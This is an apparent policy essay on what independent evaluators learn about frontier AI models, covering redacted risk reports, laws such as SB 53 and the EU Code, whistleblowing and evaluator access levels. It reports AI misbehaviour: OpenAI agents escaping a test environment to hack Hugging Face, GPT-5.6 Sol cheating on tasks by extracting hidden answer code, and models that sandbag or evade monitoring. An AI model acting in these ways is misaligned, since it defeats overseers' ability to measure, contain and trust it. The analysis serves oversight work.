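Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. These doubts matter for the next model because the argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable.

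The private version also lowered METR's opinion of one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring. It included examples of failed monitoring that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these suggested that the monitoring was weaker than a public reader would have thought. Anthropic may have had a sound security reason to withhold the examples, since they are useful to anyone who wants to evade monitoring.

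### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors in similar words. The number mattered because doubling is the test for the automated research threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "less than two" with the less definite private version. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less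 than two".

The "not yet" in the public sentence is a fair description of a best estimate that is slightly below two and probably too high. But because Anthropic published an upper limit instead of an estimate, a reader could also have understood the sentence to mean 1.2, and a company at 1.2 is in a very different position from one at 1.97. A reader who followed Grossman and Milgrom's logic would have asked why the company gave no lower figure, and would have guessed that the true one was close to two.

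In November, Mowshowitz (2026) expressed surprise in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that so many specialists had not seen the acceleration coming. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. According to Mowshowitz, people inside the companies had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up. Outsiders heard these warnings but could not check them, and many gave them little weight.

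In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. It had far more information for this assessment than it had in October. The assessment was part of a wider investigation, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

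Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her article *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is more definite, concluding from the public text that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She also cites Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before it sells shares to the public, in which Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

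This is hard to reconcile with the policy. A company that thinks it may be about to see the rate of progress double is close to expecting it, and the policy requires only an expectation. Anthropic could answer that "may" falls short of "expects", or that it isn't yet plausible to attribute a full doubling to AI. The policy does not specify how likely a doubling must be for Anthropic to count as expecting it.

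For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical AI development, and risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic arranged METR's review without waiting for the threshold, so it can't have been avoiding review in this case. Still, a company that applies its own threshold has a reason to prefer an estimate of 1.97 to one of 2.03, and no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two.

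The delay may have mattered as much as the wording. The August report described models as of 15 July. METR's reviews of it came out 97 and 113 days later. By then METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The public learned in November that a threshold might have been crossed in July, and only people with access to the private report could have learned this sooner.

### What METR could not publish

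The investigation behind the November review also produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". Some of these details were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

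The agreement did give METR the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Dye's terms, the table reduces q to zero for the items it lists, because readers know that the evidence exists. They still can't tell how much publishing it would have harmed Anthropic, so they can't distinguish a necessary redaction from a convenient one.

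METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. According to Brinsa, METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This matters because METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Another evaluator might have read the same material differently, but no other evaluator could see it.

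Anthropic asked a Claude model to assess the section on misalignment in its August report, and published the result. As The Next Web reported, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but said that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic had also redacted every detail of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the models were aligned, and Claude argued that the company could have published an abstract version. As Claude pointed out, it is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, but here it criticized its own developer, and Anthropic called the criticism fair.

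In each of these cases, the private material was more worrying than the public, as the economic theory predicts. It showed weaker monitoring, a speed-up closer to twofold, and an incident that readers never learned about. But these few cases all come from the one company that let an evaluator compare the two, so they can't show whether other developers hold back more or less.

### Anthropic's defence

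Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. AI was speeding up the company's research, he wrote, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa quotes these remarks from an Associated Press report.

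The second ground is stronger than it may look. METR had found that something at Anthropic was making AI improve about twice as fast as before. If the redacted pages explained how, publishing them could have spread the acceleration to every other developer, the outcome that worries METR most. But this ground applies only to information a rival could use. It is a poor reason to write "not yet by a factor of 2" when the estimate is just below two, because "roughly two" would have given competitors no technical help.

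Anthropic can also point out that it published more than other companies did. It let METR see internal training measurements and forecasts for a future model, and allowed METR to publish conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's. After METR's criticism, it planned to revise the February report. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, praised it for allowing the investigation. He would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all.

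Publishing this much also makes a company easier to criticize. Most of the failures that journalists and bloggers held against Anthropic in August, including the missing biological filters, were disclosed in its own risk report. A developer that had the same problems but wrote no report would have drawn less criticism. In practice, outsiders often punish companies that disclose their problems, whereas Grossman and Milgrom argued that outsiders would punish companies that stay silent.

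Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader defence in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei said that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the industry's standard. He listed costly steps that Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos, filtering aggressively for biological risks and producing long reports. Calvin had complained that the third version of the scaling policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

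*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a mixed review of the same policy. GovAI values the risk reports and Roadmaps for their transparency and hopes other companies will adopt them, but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that makes promises it won't keep.

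Anthropic has given outsiders some say in who checks its risk reports. It says that since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a report and has had to approve the reviewers. In the policy, Anthropic also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. It recommends this for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following all such recommendations alone.

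Legislators could also obtain evidence that a company has not published. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read the full METR report. Congress could then examine the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, as long as its members and their staff kept it confidential.

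## What the law makes developers reveal

The European Union and several American states have passed standing rules on what frontier developers must disclose, whereas a subpoena gets evidence from one company on one occasion. Most of the information disclosed under these rules goes to a government office in confidence, often at about the time the public gets the model, and independent evaluators see little of it.

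### Europe's forecasts

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing power in advance, the Commission can receive the notice before the model exists. But the Commission learns only that the model is large, which is true of every frontier model.

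The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet its duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under the Code, each company divides risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This estimate is close to ideal for an evaluator, because it indicates which danger the company expects next and how long the evaluator has to build a test for it. No American law now in force requires anything similar.

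A company includes the estimate in its safety framework, which it must complete at least two weeks before putting a new model on the market. It then has five business days to send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company can leave out commercially sensitive details, so an independent evaluator may never see the estimated date.

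The estimate can also be too vague or too old to use. "Between six months and three years" would count as a range of dates. Companies need to review their frameworks only once a year, unless something prompts an earlier update. If the acceleration that Cotra and colleagues found is real, a forecast that OpenAI made in January 2026 from its training losses would have been out of date by March.

The company also writes a Model Report with its full risk assessment for a particular model. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report within another 15 business days.

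### Outside testing under the Code

The Code's rules on testing give independent evaluators a firmer role. A signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get enough access, information and time to evaluate the model properly. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

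The Code is much vaguer about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't explain what any of these involves. The paper proposes three access levels to fill the gap. When it was written, in January 2026, evaluators still typically got days with a model rather than weeks.

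Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require the developer to give them access, including to source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

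These powers are strong but mostly useful once a model is on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, and its main duties may not apply to a model used only for a company's internal processes. Anthropic might never have to write a Model Report for Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

### California's quarterly reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers internal use. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its most demanding duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue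 above $500 million.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

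The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates to the office. A company can therefore start using a model internally and announce it between reports. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about 42 days before announcing it. If the timing was unrelated to a 91-day reporting cycle, there was a 46% chance that a report would fall due in those 42 days. Even then, Anthropic would have reported on Mythos only if it had finished an assessment.

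The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the law exempts them from public records requests, so nobody outside the state government can count on reading them. Legislators originally planned to make assessments of internally used models public and to require annual outside audits from 2030, but they dropped both provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

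Evaluators, like the rest of the public, get a transparency report when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish this on the day of release, which leaves evaluators no time to build a test beforehand. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can let evaluators or early testers try a model for weeks without publishing anything.

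California law lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from any document the law makes it publish, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. METR negotiated a similar arrangement with Anthropic when it published its table of redacted evidence.

#### Making companies keep their promises

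SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest releases. The group argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

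If the attorney general agreed, a voluntary promise would have created a legal duty to give outsiders information. But companies might respond by promising less. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large".

Incident reports may also give early warning, since a failure during internal use can reveal an ability that no test covered. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

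The law defines a critical incident narrowly. Most incidents must involve death, injury or the catastrophic harm described above, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases the risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

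OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's Code would probably have covered a similar incident in the EU market, since it gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Because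 incident reports are required only after an incident, they give no warning of a capability that has not yet caused one.

Illinois went further on outside scrutiny. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits cover companies' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An auditor could learn how a company decides when to test its internal models, which is useful even after the fact, but would probably not be there when a particular model first showed a dangerous ability.

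### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that keeps the industry self-regulating. The plan's main elements are internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

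In December the White House added deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also lists January dates for board reviews. The auditors may therefore start a month before they have common standards to audit against.

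The accord's value to evaluators depends on whom the companies hire and what the contracts allow. An auditor with access to internal test results could learn about a capability months before release, but it could also spend its time checking that committees met and staff signed the required forms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

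A separate executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models. As of early September, the government had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not check what the companies were supposed to share.

### Would Congress require earlier warning?

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would replace some of this with binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in when outsiders would be likely to learn about a new capability.

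Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator would have to learn about dangerous capabilities before the public could use them, but the company could already have been using the model for months. A release rule would also not affect a model that the company never intended to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could see a capability when staff first tested for it, and possibly before anyone used the model for other work. The act is the most promising of the three on this question, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the 2026 pace of releases, several generations of models could appear in that time.

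Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations could still give the regulator early information, but that would depend heavily on when the regulator could run them. All three proposals would inform the government first. Nonprofit evaluators would benefit if the regulator hired them or shared its findings.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is unusual in delaying a particular internal use, which is where most of the private lead arises.

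A 60-day wait would be longer than Anthropic is known to have used Mythos Preview before announcing it. By AISI's estimates, it would leave time for automated tests and probably for full red-teaming. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out too late to meet such a deadline. Evaluators would need to start with tests already written and review faster.

### Employees as a channel

Staff know about a capability before any regulator does, and can describe it without waiting for a quarterly report. Whether they can do so safely depends on whom they tell. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law was little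 help because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company.

Under SB 53, an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk can report it even if the company has broken no law. The company can't forbid the report by contract or punish the employee for making it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

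If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees because companies rarely write down that they dismissed someone for raising concerns.

But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and removed contractors from the bill. An engineer who notices a worrying ability while writing code would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected violation.

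SB 53 protects employees who report a problem to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix it. It does not cover reports to METR, Apollo Research or other outside evaluators. The law therefore protects an employee who tells the attorney general that the next model can design a pathogen, but not one who tells the outside evaluators writing the test for it.

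#### The dismissals at OpenAI

This gap became important on 1 October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) without disclosing the specific reasons. It did not link the firings to METR or to the hack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying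 the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three gave their own account in a letter published on 8 October and in posts on social media. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring AI systems could still be monitored, believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

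They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the news site The Information. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

Neither side has published enough to reconcile these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without revealing more confidential information, and Korbak's account of his dismissal is based on a conversation. But the claim that all three were fired for sharing secrets with METR goes beyond the evidence. Only Korbak said OpenAI had given METR as a reason, and OpenAI did not confirm it.

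SB 53 would probably have given Korbak little protection. A safety researcher may well count as a covered employee, but METR was not a protected recipient, however serious the information. If he was doing his job, he was not making the kind of report the law protects, and if he went beyond it, the law did not stop OpenAI from disciplining him. He would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had dismissed him for warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk.

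Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who work with evaluators now have reason to be careful. Much of what evaluators learn comes from informal answers about which result surprised people or which test no longer works. Employees who are unsure what the company permits will probably answer fewer such questions. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, but they would then have to decide which organisations to trust with a company's secrets.

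### The case against early disclosure

The most obvious objection is that secrets can leak. Charnock and colleagues note that even limited access to a model's internal calculations can let an evaluator work out parts of its architecture. Someone with a version without safeguards could use it for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass ideas between them. A forecast of the next dangerous capability would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and every office that received it would hold a copy.

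Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and that companies can reduce the risk with temporary accounts, access logs and rooms where visitors read documents on site. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers. These arguments are strong for a few evaluators under contract, but weaker for a law that makes companies send detailed technical information to many public offices. There is therefore a good case for requiring companies to disclose the forecast and the test results but not the training methods. For example, an evaluator can write a harder virology test without knowing how the company made its model better at virology.

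Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. Large companies can afford lawyers and long risk reports more easily than new rivals can, and they employ many of the people who understand the subject. Of the contributors to the report that Ziosi co-wrote on implementing SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI, and another works at the California office that receives the companies' reports.

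California's revenue threshold exempts most small companies from the heavier duties. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. Neither proposal would remove the companies' advantage in expertise. But having no disclosure rules would not prevent capture either, because the companies alone would decide what the public learns.

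Companies may test less if they can't hide bad results, and this is the objection to disclosure rules that should worry evaluators most. SB 53 encourages this because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, which a company can avoid by not making an assessment.

The remedy is to require companies to run tests as well as report the results. SB 53 does this indirectly, by requiring a company to explain in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and then to follow that framework. The EU's Code directly requires lighter tests at points the company sets in advance, such as a given amount of training or a new stage of development. Both let the company decide much of what it tests, so a company that expects trouble in one area can plan little testing there. An outside evaluator could notice the omission only if it could read the plan and knew enough about the coming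 model to judge which tests it needed.

### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Who tells whom | What | When | Do independent evaluators receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: safety framework | Company to AI Office | Estimated dates for exceeding the highest risk tier reached | Framework complete two weeks before release; sent within five business days | Only if the company publishes it |
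| EU Code: Model Report | Company to AI Office | Full risk assessment | By release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary at most, though evaluators testing the model should get information for their work |
| SB 53: internal use | Large developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
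| SB 53: transparency report | Developer to the public | Large developers summarise risk assessments and results | By deployment | Yes, with everyone else |
| SB 53: incidents | Developer to the same California office | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Only anonymised annual summaries |
| SB 53: whistleblowing | Safety staff to state or federal authorities, or inside the company | Catastrophic dangers and violations | At any time | No protection for telling them |
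| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer to New York and the public | Safety framework; incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The published framework |
| Illinois law | Large developer to an auditor | Safety practices | Yearly | The auditor does |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company to its auditors and board | Internal controls | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; control standards by 31 January 2027 | Only those hired as auditors |
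| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Company to a federal regulator | Evidence for approval | Before release | Not necessarily |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Company to government evaluators on site | What they find inside the company | Possibly during development | Not necessarily |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Company to a federal regulator | Evaluation results | Depends on the regulator | Not necessarily |
| Amodei's outline | Company to outside testers and evaluators on site | Risk assessments and test results | Up to 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Yes, if chosen as testers |

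## What evaluators get before a model is released

Few laws give independent evaluators a right to see an unreleased model, so most pre-deployment evaluations begin with an invitation from the developer. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies grant this access voluntarily and that, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

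Government bodies also depend on invitations. According to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK's AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The administration then changed its mind, according to an 11 October Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US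 reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

One of the models concerned was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of the model from the same day, done in partnership with Anthropic. METR, an American nonprofit, had apparently tested a model that an allied government's institute could not test.

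In the United States, five developers had agreed by May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their unreleased models, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The voluntary federal review that followed the June 2026 executive order adds a 30-day window but no power to block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.

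### What OpenAI gave METR

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR published the terms. OpenAI supplied:

- the final checkpoint, through an online interface (API) that let METR query the model without holding its weights
- a "railfree" version, which has no safety filters and does not refuse requests
- the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers
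- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year

OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and accounts of incidents involving the model.

METR began with its usual software tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted the cheating, so METR considered none of its figures robust. To answer its main question, whether the model was far ahead of others in software and research work, METR therefore had to rely partly on scores that OpenAI had measured and shared. It concluded from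 those scores and the long-term trend in AI that the model was not far ahead.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides informally understood that the staff would look for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under the same kind of agreement and review.

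OpenAI's right to block publication matters most when the findings are bad, because an evaluator is most likely to find something alarming in non-public material such as incident reports and results from a railfree version of the model. METR says OpenAI did not use this right, and called the evaluation "an excellent step forward". It sees value in trying out such arrangements before they are formalized.

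METR published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. In its system card, OpenAI linked to the full report and added its own summary. It tentatively attributed the cheating to better instruction following and to training that made the model more persistent. It repeated METR's judgement that the model would not fully automate AI research, but left out the warning about oversight.

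### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. It can also let the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce an answer. The evaluator also gets the gradients, which show how a slight change to each weight would affect the model's error.

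METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, as Charnock and colleagues use the term. It got more than many black-box evaluators, who receive neither the model's raw reasoning nor a version without refusals.

Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access with information and time to define three levels, which they match to the EU Code's three standards for "appropriate" access:

- **AL1 ("best practice")** provides black-box access to several versions of the model, basic information and at least 20 business days. Evaluators would probably catch only obvious dangers, so the paper suggests this level for minor updates and low-risk models.
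- **AL2 ("the state of the art")** adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. Evaluators could catch abilities that a model's refusals hide, and safeguards that fail under a targeted attack.
- **AL3 ("more innovative")** adds white-box access, full internal test reports and more time. Evaluators could catch a model that underperforms on purpose, or a company that has drawn the wrong conclusion from its own results.

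According to the paper, AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Brundage and colleagues start from the company instead of the model. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | Errors it could catch | Errors it would miss |
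|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
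| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very loosely that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote.

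An evaluator at AAL-1 could test the model on offer thoroughly and never learn that the company was already using a stronger one. Even at AAL-2, auditors would have to trust the company not to hide a training run. They would routinely review large training runs in progress only at AAL-3 and above, and outsiders would learn the most about upcoming capabilities during those runs.

### How shallow access misleads

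A false negative occurs when a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how this could happen. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused a DNA-screening task like the one SecureBio had given GPT-5.5. The railfree version reliably found a way past one commercial screening algorithm, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. An evaluator with only the launch version would have recorded no success.

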